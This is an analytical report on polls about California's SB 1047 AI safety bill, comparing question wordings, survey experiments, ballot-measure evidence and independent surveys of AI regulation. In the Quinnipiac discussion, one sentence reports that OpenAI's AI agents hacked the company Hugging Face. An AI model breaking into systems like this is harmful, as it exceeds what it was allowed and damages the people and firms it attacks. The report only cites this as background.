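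Denise Davis defended the question on CalChamber's behalf, telling The American Prospect that it came directly from language in the bill and highlighted the penalties developers could face. That is a reasonable defence of the dollar figure, but it doesn't explain why the survey applied the penalties to small startups. From the New World was also telling readers that the fines could bankrupt a small company, so CalChamber did not make up the claim for the poll. AI Political Pulse had complained in July that critics were confusing the bill's ordinary civil penalties with the harsher consequences of lying on compliance forms.

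Wiener called the question the most manipulative push poll question he had ever seen and said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored SB 1047, said the Chamber could not get a majority against the bill even with such leading questions. The American Prospect asked a Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill to judge the two sides' polls. The strategist called the Chamber's question "really badly biased" and was surprised that it had produced only 46 percent opposition. The strategist considered AIPI's wording "a much fairer question" but said people could argue about which arguments AIPI should have included.

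The strategist was anonymous, and Lovely, who chose to quote this verdict, was sympathetic to the bill. But a comparison of the questions supports the verdict. AIPI's choice of arguments probably helped its side, while Bold Decision presented only one side's arguments and misstated whom the bill would affect.

Rosenblatt's summary presents the pollster's argument as the voters' own opinion. It says likely voters "express great concern" that laws such as SB 1047 may hamper innovation and hurt jobs, but none of the five published questions asked about this. Rather, 46 percent of respondents opposed the bill after being told that companies, investment and jobs might leave.

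AIPI had finished its early August survey only four days before Bold Decision began, and the bill did not change in between. AIPI found net support of plus 40 points (65 to 25) and Bold Decision found minus 18 (28 to 46), a difference of 58 points. If *s* and *o* are the shares who support and oppose a bill, the standard error of net support is

√((*s* + *o* − (*s* − *o*)²) / *n*).

AIPI's stated margin of error implies an effective sample of about 400, which gives a standard error of 4.3 points. Bold Decision's standard error is 2.7 points if one ignores weighting, as the memo does. With these standard errors, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 10 points between the two polls.

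A different mix of voters can't explain the gap either. In AIPI's survey, Republicans supported the bill less than any other party group, but 57 percent of them still supported it. If wording made no difference, Bold Decision would have found about twice as much support as it did even if it had interviewed only Republicans. Most of the gap must come from what the two pollsters asked and told people.

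It is impossible to say how much each part of the Chamber's survey contributed. The claim about startups, the absence of any supporting argument and the earlier question about jobs may all have lowered support. Bold Decision also offered "neutral" as an answer, which 26 percent chose, whereas only about 10 percent of AIPI's respondents took no side. The Chamber's wording reduced support more than it increased opposition, with support 37 points lower than in AIPI's figures and opposition 21 points higher.

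### The joint poll

At the time of the joint poll, Ball was a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and wrote a newsletter on AI policy. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes him as a prominent critic of SB 1047 who later became a White House adviser on AI.

The first question that AIPI and Ball wrote left out the charge of fear mongering and described the bill more concretely. Respondents read that the bill would require developers of large models to implement safety protocols, conduct audits and certify compliance. They also read that it would create a state board to regulate the models and allow the Attorney General to bring civil actions. The table compares this question with the earlier ones from AIPI and Bold Decision.

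| | AIPI, July | Bold Decision, August | AIPI and Ball, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presented as fact | Safety tests; liability for catastrophic harm if developers did not take precautions | A new state agency; large fines on small startups | Safety protocols, audits, certification, a state board and civil actions |
| Case for the bill | AI could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | AI could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons |
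| Case against the bill | Less innovation, fear mongering, red tape, companies leaving, harm to small and open-source developers | Companies leaving with investment and jobs | Concentration of power in the industry, harm to open-source AI |
| Argument given last | Against | Against | For |
| Support to opposition | 59% to 20% | 28% to 46% | 62% to 25% |

The joint poll in September found 62 percent in support and 25 percent opposed, almost the same as the 65 to 25 that AIPI had found by itself in early August. Among people who took a side, support was 71 percent in September and 72 percent in August. If the fear mongering line and the vaguer description had produced AIPI's large majorities, support should have fallen when Ball helped rewrite them.

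This is the best evidence that AIPI's wording had not created the majority, but other changes to the question may have hidden an effect of the wording. The supporters' case now came last, which may have helped them. The question also gave the bill's full official name, which begins "Safe and Secure Innovation". Legislators choose such titles partly to make bills attractive, and a respondent who knew nothing else about SB 1047 might have taken the title as a description of the bill.

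The rewriting made much more difference when respondents had to compare the two sides' arguments. The supporters' lead fell from 54 points in early August to 26 in September. In the August version, opponents argued that the bill would harm innovation and that supporters were fear mongering. Seventy percent of respondents agreed more with supporters and 16 percent with opponents. In the September version, opponents argued that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry, that legislation should focus on current harms, and that the national government should deal with long-term risks. Fifty-four percent agreed more with supporters and 28 percent with opponents.

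That comparison may somewhat overstate the change, because the August lead was unusually big. In July, with the same opposing arguments as in August, the lead was 41 points (57 to 16). More people were undecided in July, so the fairer comparison is among those who chose a side. Supporters made up 78 percent of that group in July, 81 percent in August and 66 percent in September, which is still about two to one. Better opposing arguments therefore seem to have reduced support by 12 to 15 points by this measure.

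Answers to this question changed a lot while support for the bill did not, possibly because respondents judged the bill mainly on the idea of regulating powerful AI and paid little attention to the arguments until they had to choose between them. Another possibility is that the opposing case in the first question was still weak. It covered only the concentration of power and open-source AI, which may have seemed remote to most voters. The arguments for leaving long-term risks to the national government and concentrating on current harms came later.

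The lead shrank again when AIPI and Ball named some of the people and organisations on each side. The supporters included most of the legislature, the *Los Angeles Times*, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and a large labour union. The opponents included former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco mayor London Breed, academics, startups and investors. Forty-eight percent sided with the supporters, 33 percent sided with the opponents and 19 percent were unsure.

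Almost all of this further decline was among Democrats. They favored the supporters' side by 37 points (61 to 24) when they saw only the arguments, but by 18 points (50 to 32) once they saw the names. Among Republicans, the lead fell from 11 points to 9. The most likely explanation is that some Democrats hesitated when they learned that Pelosi and Breed opposed the bill and Musk supported it. The names may not account for the whole change, because the question also introduced new arguments, including the claim that vague and burdensome rules would hurt startups, though it is hard to see why those arguments would have moved Democrats but barely moved Republicans.

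AIPI's release describes support as "strong across party lines" even on this question. Support was 50 percent among Democrats, 47 percent among Republicans and 45 percent among independents. Supporters outnumbered opponents in every group but were not a majority in any.

The polls got different results on whether states should regulate AI, but they also offered respondents different options. In July, AIPI found that 57 percent wanted California to lead on regulation and 16 percent wanted it to avoid harsh rules, but it did not offer federal regulation as an alternative. Bold Decision did, and found that 51 percent thought AI safety policy was best addressed at the federal level, against 25 percent for the states. In the joint poll, 47 percent thought California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34 percent wanted only the federal government to act, to avoid a patchwork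 of confusing state laws. These results are compatible, since many Californians may have preferred a federal law but still wanted a state law if Congress did nothing.

Alexander described the joint poll as a collaboration between both sides to find a fair wording. That overstates how much of the opposition took part, since Ball did not represent CalChamber or the companies lobbying against the bill. The opening question contained none of the Chamber's economic case. It did not mention companies leaving California, lost jobs, compliance costs or how large the penalties could be.

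The question also left out facts that favoured the bill. Respondents did not learn that the bill covered only developers who spent very large sums on a model, or that those developers would write their own safety protocols. Mentioning the spending threshold might have reassured people who were worried about small companies. So the omissions do not all bias the result in the same direction, and nobody can tell from this poll whether a fuller description would have raised or lowered support.

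AIPI did not identify in its release who wrote which sentences, or include any comment from Ball on the results. It is unclear what Ball asked for and did not get. In the essay that Alexander quotes, written after the veto, Ball warned that AI safety advocates might ally themselves with unions and other critics of technology, and conceded that "public sentiment about AI" could make this the easiest path for them. Ball did not argue there that the public was on the opponents' side.

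Ball was more sceptical about what such support meant. More than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had backed SB 1047, and Ball thought many of them knew little about catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. Ball was writing about the actors, but the same could be true of some poll respondents. If so, part of the 62 percent reflected a general wish to restrain AI, and a quite different bill might have polled just as well.

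## Experiments on how wording changes answers

Comparing the wording of two questions can suggest that one is more slanted, but it can't show how many percentage points the wording shifts the answers. To measure that, survey researchers use a split-sample experiment, in which they divide one sample at random, ask each part a different version of the question and compare the answers. Researchers have been doing this for about 100 years, according to Krosnick (2010) in *Experiments for Evaluating Survey Questions*.

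Kaufman (2018), in *An Automated Method to Estimate Survey Question Bias*, puts the logic in an equation. The answer *y* that person *i* gives to question *q* is

*y*ᵢ,q = θᵢ + β_q + εᵢ,q,

where θ is the person's real preference, β is the push from the wording and ε is random error. Random assignment gives both groups the same average θ, apart from chance. When researchers subtract one group's average answer from the other's, θ cancels out and leaves the difference between the two pushes. AIPI and Bold Decision interviewed separate samples, so a comparison of their results also includes any difference in θ. Kaufman adds that no political question has a β of zero, which means that a split sample can show how slanted one wording is relative to another but can't identify a neutral one.

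### One-sided questions

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran some of the best-known split-sample experiments. In one, they asked whether there should be a law requiring people to lower the heat in their homes during a serious fuel shortage. Support was 29.4 percent when the question ended with "or do you oppose such a law?" and 38.3 percent when it did not (Shaeffer, Krosnick and colleagues, 2005, *Comparing the Quality of Data Obtained by Minimally Balanced and Fully Balanced Attitude Questions*). One likely reason is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes.

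Briefly mentioning the other side seems to be enough to prevent this. In two national polls in 2002, Shaeffer and colleagues asked half the respondents whether the government "is or is not" doing enough to protect citizens' rights, and gave the other half a longer version that spelled out both positions. In the first poll, 67.4 percent of those given the short version and 66.5 percent of those given the long one said the government was doing enough. In the second, the shares were 64.2 and 63.6 percent.

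Most of the SB 1047 polls let people choose between supporting and opposing the bill, so they already had this kind of balance. AIPI's July question on liability is more exposed to acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of content, because it asked people whether they agreed with a statement. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (2005) refers to more than five decades of research on how acquiescence distorts such answers. The format is still common. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* looked at 28 studies of belief in false or conspiratorial claims and found that 27 used agree–disagree, yes–no or true–false questions.

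The arguments in a question affect answers more than formal balance does. *Web survey experiments on fully balanced, minimally balanced and unbalanced rating scales* summarises Schuman and Presser's telephone experiments as finding no significant effect from formal balance, which makes the fuel question look like an exception. But answers did sometimes change when the question included a substantive counterargument, and the effect depended on which counterargument was used. The joint poll fits this pattern, since the supporters' lead fell when AIPI and Ball included better arguments for the opposing side.

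Changing a single phrase in a question can have a very large effect on the answers. Kaufman cites an experiment by Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault on whether to let a hate group hold a rally. When the question began "Given the importance of free speech", 85 percent were in favour, and when it began "Given the risk of violence", 45 percent were. That 40-point difference is slightly larger than the gap in support for SB 1047 between AIPI's early August survey and the Bold Decision poll.

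Arguments against a proposal may also be more powerful than arguments for it. Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz (2021), in *Ballot Initiatives and Status Quo Bias*, attribute this to a general tendency to give negative information more weight. In an experiment, *All or Nothing* varied how it asked people about three real ballot measures from 2022, each with several provisions. It also found a negativity bias, which was strongest on the most complex and least polarised measure. SB 1047 was complex and divided people within both parties. If voters let one provision they dislike outweigh several they like, that could help explain why AIPI found more support for the bill's main provisions than for the bill as a whole.

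### Bills that respondents have never heard of

Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop asked people whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law he had invented. A third gave a firm opinion, according to the University of Cincinnati news item *Vanity Fair* (2019), which covers a magazine article that retold the story.

Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, ran a split-sample experiment and a replication with three invented issues. They concluded that people answer largely because of pressure from the form of the question and the way interviewers handle "don't know". An online poll with a visible "not sure" option should reduce that pressure. AIPI's July survey apparently lacked one, which would explain why almost everyone rated the bill's strictness.

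Respondents who knew nothing about SB 1047 beforehand could judge only the pollsters' description of it. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many voters have no settled opinion on policy questions. According to Kaufman's summary of later panel studies, which interview the same people repeatedly, respondents often favour a policy in one interview, oppose it in the next and favour it again in the third. Some of this instability averages out across a large sample, but the effect of a slanted description does not, because it pushes many uncertain people in the same direction.

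Shaeffer and colleagues cite several studies in which people chose an offered "don't know" more often late in a questionnaire, as they grew tired. Fatigue may explain part of the rise in "not sure" answers over the course of AIPI's July survey, but it probably wasn't the main cause, because the survey had only fifteen questions.

### Whether experts can spot a slanted question

Kaufman wrote eleven questions about guns, medical marijuana and refugees, and randomly assigned them to 1,000 people online. The questions on each topic differed mainly in their opening phrase. Twelve political scientists and opinion researchers tried to rank the versions on each topic by how liberal the answers would be. They hardly agreed with one another, and their average ranking had a correlation of −0.16 with the results, slightly worse than guessing. For example, they expected a reminder about averting a humanitarian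 crisis to produce the most support for admitting refugees, but it produced the least of the four versions.

About 250 people answered each version, so some of the real differences may have been too small for anyone to predict. The one-sidedness of the Bold Decision question is also much easier to see than the variations Kaufman tested. Still, experts seem to be poor at guessing the size of wording effects, and the result is a reason for caution about such guesses, including the Democratic strategist's expectation that the Chamber's wording would produce more opposition.

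Kaufman also trained a computer program on speeches and press releases from Congress to score how Republican or Democratic a question's wording was. Kaufman reports a correlation of 0.69 between the program's ranking and the results, but the ranks printed in the paper give only about 0.36 for the program and −0.28 for the experts. The program did better than the experts on either calculation, but perhaps not very well. It would be of little use for SB 1047, where the main dispute was not between the parties, and Kaufman warns against relying on it for any single pair of questions.

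No published experiment appears to have randomly varied the wording of a question about SB 1047 or any other frontier AI bill. The closest is *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint experiment in which respondents chose between two hypothetical proposals. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether government or technology firms developed them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. This design can show which features of a regulation people care about, but not how much a pollster's description changes support for a given bill.

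### Ballot measures as an outside check

Ballot measures differ from polls because people vote on an actual law after both sides have had a chance to campaign. Jonathan Robinson of Catalist, a voter data company, and the political scientists Christopher Warshaw and John Sides compared the results of about 200 state measures with estimates of opinion on the same subject in the same state. Interviewed in *When public opinion goes to the ballot box* (Grossmann, 2022), Robinson put the correlation at 0.6 to 0.7. So polls help predict which proposals will do well, but big majorities in polls tend to shrink at the ballot box. Morris (2021), in *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling*, points out that this happened to popular conservative proposals as well as liberal ones, which means a liberal slant in the polls can't explain it.

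The 2016 votes in Nevada and Maine on background checks for private gun sales are striking examples. Warshaw estimated the 86 percent figure below from survey data. The other figures come from Ballotpedia's *Nevada Background Checks for Gun Purchases, Question 1 (2016)* and *Maine Background Checks for Gun Sales, Question 3 (2016)*.

| | Nevada | Maine |
|---|---|---|
| Support for background checks in general | 86% | 90% (2013) |
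| First 2016 poll listed on the measure | 66% to 28% (July) | 66% to 26% (March) |
| September polls | 66% to 25%; 58% to 32% | 61% to 33% |
| Late October polls | 59% to 34%; 54% to 38% | 52% to 43% |
| Vote | 50.5% to 49.5% | 48.2% to 51.8% |
| Raised by supporters | $19.8 million | $7.3 million |
| Raised by opponents | $6.7 million | $1.3 million |

Net support in the first polls was 38 points in Nevada and 41 in Maine, close to the 40 points AIPI found for SB 1047 in early August 2024. By election day, net support had fallen to 1 point in Nevada and -4 points in Maine, although supporters had raised far more money than opponents in both states.

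Support fell between the polls on the general idea and the vote, and a little over half of that drop had already appeared in the first polls on the specific measures. This split is only approximate because the polls came from different organisations. But it suggests that people like the idea of background checks more than a particular law requiring them, even before opponents have spent much money. The same might be true of AI safety testing.

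Mark Mellman, who polled for the Nevada supporters, thinks the votes are a worse guide to opinion than polls. In *Polls vs. initiative results*, he reports that support differed by 25 points when he tested several lawyers' drafts of ballot language for the same measure. He also complains that opponents won votes by falsely claiming that lending a gun to a niece on a hunting trip would be a crime, when the measure specifically allowed it. The Chamber's claim about small startups may have worked the same way.

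Campaigns also inform people. For *The Dynamics of Public Opinion in Direct Democracy Campaigns*, Petitpas and Sciarini interviewed new samples of voters each day before two California votes on sports betting and two Swiss referendums. Voters learned more about the arguments and the parties' positions, which helped them vote in line with their own views, though how much they learned varied a lot between measures. A fall in support can therefore reflect misinformation, learning or both. Robinson suggested that some average of polls and votes is probably the fairest measure of what the public wants.

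Support may fall between polls and votes partly because people are reluctant to change the law. *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates?* (Robinson, Warshaw and Sides, 2023) describes a May 2022 experiment with about 6,000 people on four policies, including background checks and marijuana legalisation. Some respondents saw a standard question, others saw one that emphasised the change from current law, and others saw ballot language. Robinson and colleagues concluded that a bias towards the status quo probably explains some of the gap between polls and votes but not all of it. The effect did not always go in the expected direction. Robinson told Grossmann that the people who shifted were mostly unsure or only weakly in favour.

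Some people may not realise that a proposal would change the law. Ballotpedia's Maine page cites a Yale survey in which 41 percent of Americans wrongly thought federal law already required background checks for all gun purchases. A respondent who assumed AI companies already had to test their models for dangerous capabilities could have supported SB 1047 without thinking of it as new regulation.

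CalMatters (2019) analysed about 80 California ballot measures that the Public Policy Institute of California had polled since 1998. Net support fell by an average of 6.6 points a month before the election. It fell for 71 percent of the measures and rose for 29 percent. CalMatters also cites a study of initiatives from 1976 to 2004, which found that measures lost support twice as fast when opponents spent more than twice as much as supporters as when supporters spent more than twice as much as opponents.

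At the average rate, a lead of 40 points would last about six months. This is only an illustration, because the rates varied enormously and opponents of SB 1047 needed to persuade legislators and the governor, not millions of voters. A well-known opponent can make support fall faster. Proposition 30, a 2022 measure to tax the highest earners, led by 49 to 37 percent in late September, but CalMatters' *Where do the voters stand?* reports that support was down to 41 percent by mid-October, after opponents publicised Governor Newsom's opposition. Newsom might have had a similar effect on public support for SB 1047 by campaigning against it.

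Most of the decline in support usually happens before the last polls. Elections Etc's *Do people tend to vote against change in referendums* (2016) compared 99 national referendums with polls from the final ten days and found that the status quo did only 3.3 points better than in those polls. High support in an early poll does not always fall. The Fulcrum's *Public policy polling* cites a Maine measure against foreign spending on elections, which won 86 percent of the vote after a national survey had found 79 percent support for the idea.

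### A wording test for SB 1047

The August 2024 polls allow a rough guess at how many people the wording affected. Suppose AIPI's and Bold Decision's samples were alike and each wording pushed people only in its intended direction. Then the 28 percent who supported the bill in Bold Decision's poll would have supported it under either wording, and the 25 percent who opposed it in AIPI's poll would have opposed it under either wording. The remaining 47 percent would have changed their answer with the wording or taken no side.

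A split-sample test could have checked this directly. One organisation would have interviewed a single sample of Californian voters over the same few days, with the same answer options for everyone. It would have assigned each person at random to one of six versions, or arms:

| Arm | What respondents read | Sample | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AIPI's July question | 1,000 | With arm 3: the total effect of wording |
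| 2 | The joint poll's question | 500 | With arm 1: the effect of Ball's involvement |
| 3 | Bold Decision's question alone | 1,000 | Baseline for arms 4 to 6 |
| 4 | Bold Decision's question after its questions on investment and jobs | 500 | With arm 3: the effect of question order |
| 5 | Bold Decision's question, with the $100 million threshold in place of the claim about startups | 500 | With arm 3: the effect of that claim |
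| 6 | Bold Decision's question plus the supporters' main argument | 500 | With arm 3: the effect of leaving out one side |

The sample sizes follow from a standard formula. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference *d* between two equal arms, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each arm needs about

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *D* / *d*²

people, where *p* is the average level of support and *D* is the design effect from weighting. With *p* at one half, *D* at 1.3 as in the joint poll, and *d* at 10 points, *n* is about 510. A gap as large as 37 points would show up with a few dozen people per arm. Most of the 4,000 interviews would go towards finding out which parts of the wording caused it.

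These comparisons would measure the effect of wording, but to find out how many people already had an opinion of the bill, the survey would need to ask before describing it. According to Marshall (2019), in *Forecasting Issue Elections through Message Testing*, campaign polls usually ask for an "uninformed" voting intention first and test arguments afterwards. Here, everyone would first see a short list of bills by name only, including SB 1047 and an invented AI bill, and could answer that they hadn't heard enough to say. If 20 percent gave an opinion on SB 1047 and 12 percent gave one on the invented bill, many of the opinions on SB 1047 would probably be guesses too.

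Asking for people's opinions both before and after the experimental treatment should not spoil the experiment. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) tested designs of this kind by rerunning six classic experiments with 13,163 people, and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*. Asking twice usually makes the results more precise because researchers can account for each person's initial opinion. This benefit would be small for SB 1047 if most people began with no opinion.

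The decisive test would compare how much wording changes the answers of people who already had an opinion with how much it changes everyone else's. If AIPI's and Bold Decision's questions produced similar answers in the first group but very different ones in the second, the published polls mostly measured reactions to their own descriptions. If wording shifted both groups' answers by 30 or 40 points, even the opinions people already held were weak. If neither group's answers changed much, the gap between the original polls must have come from their samples or some other difference. With 1,000 people in each of the two main arms, a fifth of them with a prior opinion, the test could reliably detect a difference of about 18 points between the wording effects in the two groups.

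Interviewing the same people again a month later, with the descriptions for arms 1 and 3 swapped, would show how many kept the same view under both. A legislator could expect most of those who supported SB 1047 both times to keep supporting it after an opposing campaign.

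## Surveys by pollsters with no stake in a bill

Universities and news organisations find at least as much support for AI safety rules as advocates' polls found for SB 1047, which suggests that the bill's large majorities in those polls were not due only to the advocates' wording. But these pollsters asked about regulation in general, and none appears to have asked about SB 1047 itself. A voter can want AI companies regulated, object to a particular bill and choose a candidate because of another issue, such as grocery prices, so support for regulation, support for a bill and voting decisions each need separate evidence.

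### Support for safety rules in general

The largest recent majority comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. Eighty-six percent of American adults supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, gives the sample as 1,202 adults, surveyed from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. The main questions and answers were:

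| What Quinnipiac asked | Answers |
|---|---|
| Whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even at the price of slower development | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| How concerned people were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
| How important it is for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems | Very 74%, somewhat 17%, not so 3%, not at all 4% |
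| Which was more concerning: humans using AI to harm humanity, or autonomous AI agents doing so | Humans 52%, AI agents 33% |
| Whether AI will do more harm or good in people's day-to-day lives | Harm 53%, good 34% |

The question on safety standards included a downside, slower development, while Binder's question about SB 1047 included none. But many respondents wanted slower development anyway. On a separate question with four options, 47 percent wanted AI companies to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. For most people, then, the warning may have been one more reason to say yes. The question left out the downsides that opponents of SB 1047 stressed, such as lost jobs or harm to small developers.

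Quinnipiac, which had no bill to promote, found 86 percent support, more than AIPI found in July 2024. In AIPI's poll, 74 percent backed general safety measures and 59 percent backed SB 1047 after reading arguments from both sides. But Quinnipiac's poll came two years later. By September 2026, according to Claims Journal, OpenAI's AI agents had hacked the company Hugging Face, and the head of Anthropic had promised to slow the development of its most advanced models. Some of Quinnipiac's 86 percent may have formed their views in response to those events, so the poll is weak evidence of what voters thought in 2024.

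*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found broad support for regulating AI in a national survey from 2023, before SB 1047. People who saw more risk in AI or trusted the government were more likely to favour restrictions, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to.

Several organisations have since asked about the pace of AI development, with similar results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a late September survey of 2,140 people by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. In that survey, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* put the figures at 63 and 2 percent. Pew's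 respondents could say they were not sure, and 16 percent did. The share who said "too quickly" was almost the same with or without that option, which suggests that it does not depend on pushing undecided people into an answer.

These results also ease the worry about AIPI's opt-in panels. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026), for a July survey on the same panel, explains that NORC selects households at random and contacts them by mail, email, telephone and in person. People don't join the panel by signing themselves up. YouGov (2026), which uses an opt-in panel, found in May that 71 percent of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, a few points higher than in the random samples. That difference is far too small to turn a minority into a majority.

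The type of panel or the wording may affect the party split more. A later YouGov poll, at the start of June, found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. In Labow's figures, the shares were 76 and 54 percent, a gap of 22 points. Both polls found majorities in each party.

People also rank safety above competing aims. According to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), 81 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI innovation, and 14 percent did the reverse. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe a poll in which people rated each government priority separately instead of choosing between them. About eight in ten said it was extremely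 or very important to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

People can want AI rules without trusting the government to write them. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* reports that 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and 59 percent had little or none in companies' ability to develop it responsibly. This distrust could make a general promise of safety more popular than a bill that creates a new public body. The Chamber of Commerce's poll may have drawn on this distrust by using the phrase "state bureaucrats".

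Americans do not respond negatively to every poll question about AI. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45 percent agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35 percent that it would make life worse. Quinnipiac asked about daily life and found the opposite balance. In the Wisconsin survey, 70 percent expected harmful unintended outcomes and 52 percent expected valuable ones, so at least a fifth of respondents expected both. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports for Gallup that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries, although worry was high in Western ones.

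### Choosing between packages of rules

Most of these questions let people approve of safety without giving up much else they want. The conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* was a stricter test. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States each saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals and had to pick one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in their aim (safety or innovation), their authors and their reach.

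Making respondents choose between two proposals limits acquiescence, because they cannot agree with both. The same respondents also rated every proposal on a seven-point scale, which allowed them to rate all of them highly. On average, even the less popular kinds of proposal scored above the midpoint. Chinese respondents rated everything higher than people elsewhere did, which the researchers attributed mainly to differences in how people use rating scales. When people had to choose, they favoured safety over innovation by 12 points, about four times the gap on either of the other two features.

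The 12 points need some translation. Respondents always picked one proposal from each pair, so proposals aimed at safety won about 56 percent of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44 percent. But in 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same aim, and those pairs say nothing about which aim people prefer. If *q* is the share who chose safety when the aims differed, then

0.43 × 0.50 + 0.57 × *q* = 0.56,

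which makes *q* about 60 percent. That is a clear majority, but much smaller than Quinnipiac's 81 to 14.

The two results come from different populations. The preference for safety was weaker in India and China, and in China it was not statistically significant. The United States was among the three countries where it was strongest. Careless answers also pull the result towards 50 percent. About 39 percent of respondents failed an attention check, and respondents chose the first proposal on the screen 56 percent of the time. However, the preference for safety was only slightly stronger among those who passed the check. The more important difference may be that respondents had to weigh each proposal's other features too, as they would with a real bill.

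American respondents also preferred rules made by government to rules made by technology firms, and left–right ideology made no significant difference to the preference for safety. These findings are encouraging for supporters of AI safety bills, but respondents chose between pairs of proposals that both regulated AI, so they could not choose to leave it unregulated. In addition, the experiment concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, not the testing of frontier models.

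### Giving people more information

Pollsters can also test whether support is shallow by teaching people about the subject and seeing whether they change their minds. In a deliberative poll, participants answer a questionnaire, read briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts and then answer again. A control group answers without taking part in the discussions. News events during the study should affect both groups, so organisers can attribute any extra change among participants to deliberation.

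The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one such poll from October 2025. It had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The poll was about Colorado's law on consumer protection and AI, which covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people in areas such as hiring, health care and housing. Participants' informed opinions on whether a landlord may use software to reject a tenant don't show whether they would support a frontier AI safety bill like SB 1047.

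The groups were also small. For two simple random samples of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the margin of error on the difference between them is at most

1.96 × √(0.25/*n*₁ + 0.25/*n*₂).

That is about 9 points for the national groups and 18 for the Colorado groups. Comparing each person's answers before and after deliberation can detect smaller changes, but the Colorado results in particular could establish only large ones.

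In November 2025, Stanford held a second forum, where 503 participants from the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. That subject is closer to frontier models, but the partners listed by the Freeman Spogli Institute included Meta and Microsoft, which have an interest in how governments regulate AI.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) uses a cheaper method, an online questionnaire that gives people background information and arguments on both sides before they judge a policy. Its February 2024 survey of 3,610 registered voters included a proposal for testing AI programs in advance, taken from the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2022 federal bill. According to slides from Voice of the People (2024), a non-profit that works with the programme, 86 percent found convincing the argument that the government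 should act before harm occurs, including 86 percent of Republicans, 89 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of independents.

Of the polls by pollsters with no stake in SB 1047, this survey came closest to testing the bill's main idea while it was before the legislature. It was still not a close match, because the federal proposal covered matters such as data privacy and bias, and someone can find an argument convincing but still oppose the policy. According to The Fulcrum, the survey showed that Americans were wary of government regulation but more wary of unconstrained AI. Bold Decision's question on SB 1047 gave people reasons to worry about regulation but none to worry about unconstrained AI.

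The programme's 2025 questionnaire also measured how much people had heard or read about concerns over AI programs. Twenty-eight percent had heard or read a lot, 37 percent some, 24 percent a little and 11 percent nothing. Half of independents had heard little or nothing. The question was about AI concerns in general, and presumably far fewer people would have heard of any particular bill.

### Surveys of Californians

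The state's best-known independent pollsters, the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) and the Institute of Governmental Studies at Berkeley, do not appear to have asked about safety rules for frontier AI models. PPIC has asked about attitudes to AI and its effects on work. In December 2024, shortly after the veto, Jefferson Public Radio's *Just over half of Californians have negative views of AI* (2024) reported on a PPIC survey. According to CapRadio, though, two-thirds of respondents to the same survey weren't concerned that AI would lead their employers to cut their jobs or hours. A year later, PPIC's *Californians and Their Economic Well-Being* (2025) again mentioned AI in connection with job security.

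In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment's California programme found significant majorities for policies to reduce the risks of AI, including whistleblower protection, which SB 1047 would also have provided. But Californians worried most about privacy, spam, misinformation and cybersecurity. Of these, only cybersecurity was a central concern of SB 1047, and only for attacks on an enormous scale.

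Californians are closely divided on whether the state should act alone. DHM Research's *Californians are using AI at work but still doubt its payoff* reports that 42 percent wanted California to lead on AI regulation even if its rules differed from federal standards, 38 percent preferred national rules to avoid a patchwork, and 20 percent were unsure. The joint poll by AIPI and Dean Ball, which asked what California should do if Congress remained inactive, found a 13-point lead for state action. Bold Decision, polling for the Chamber of Commerce, found a 26-point lead for federal action. DHM's 4-point lead for state action falls between the two sides' results, and its question stated a drawback of state action without assuming that Congress would fail to act.

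### How much voters care

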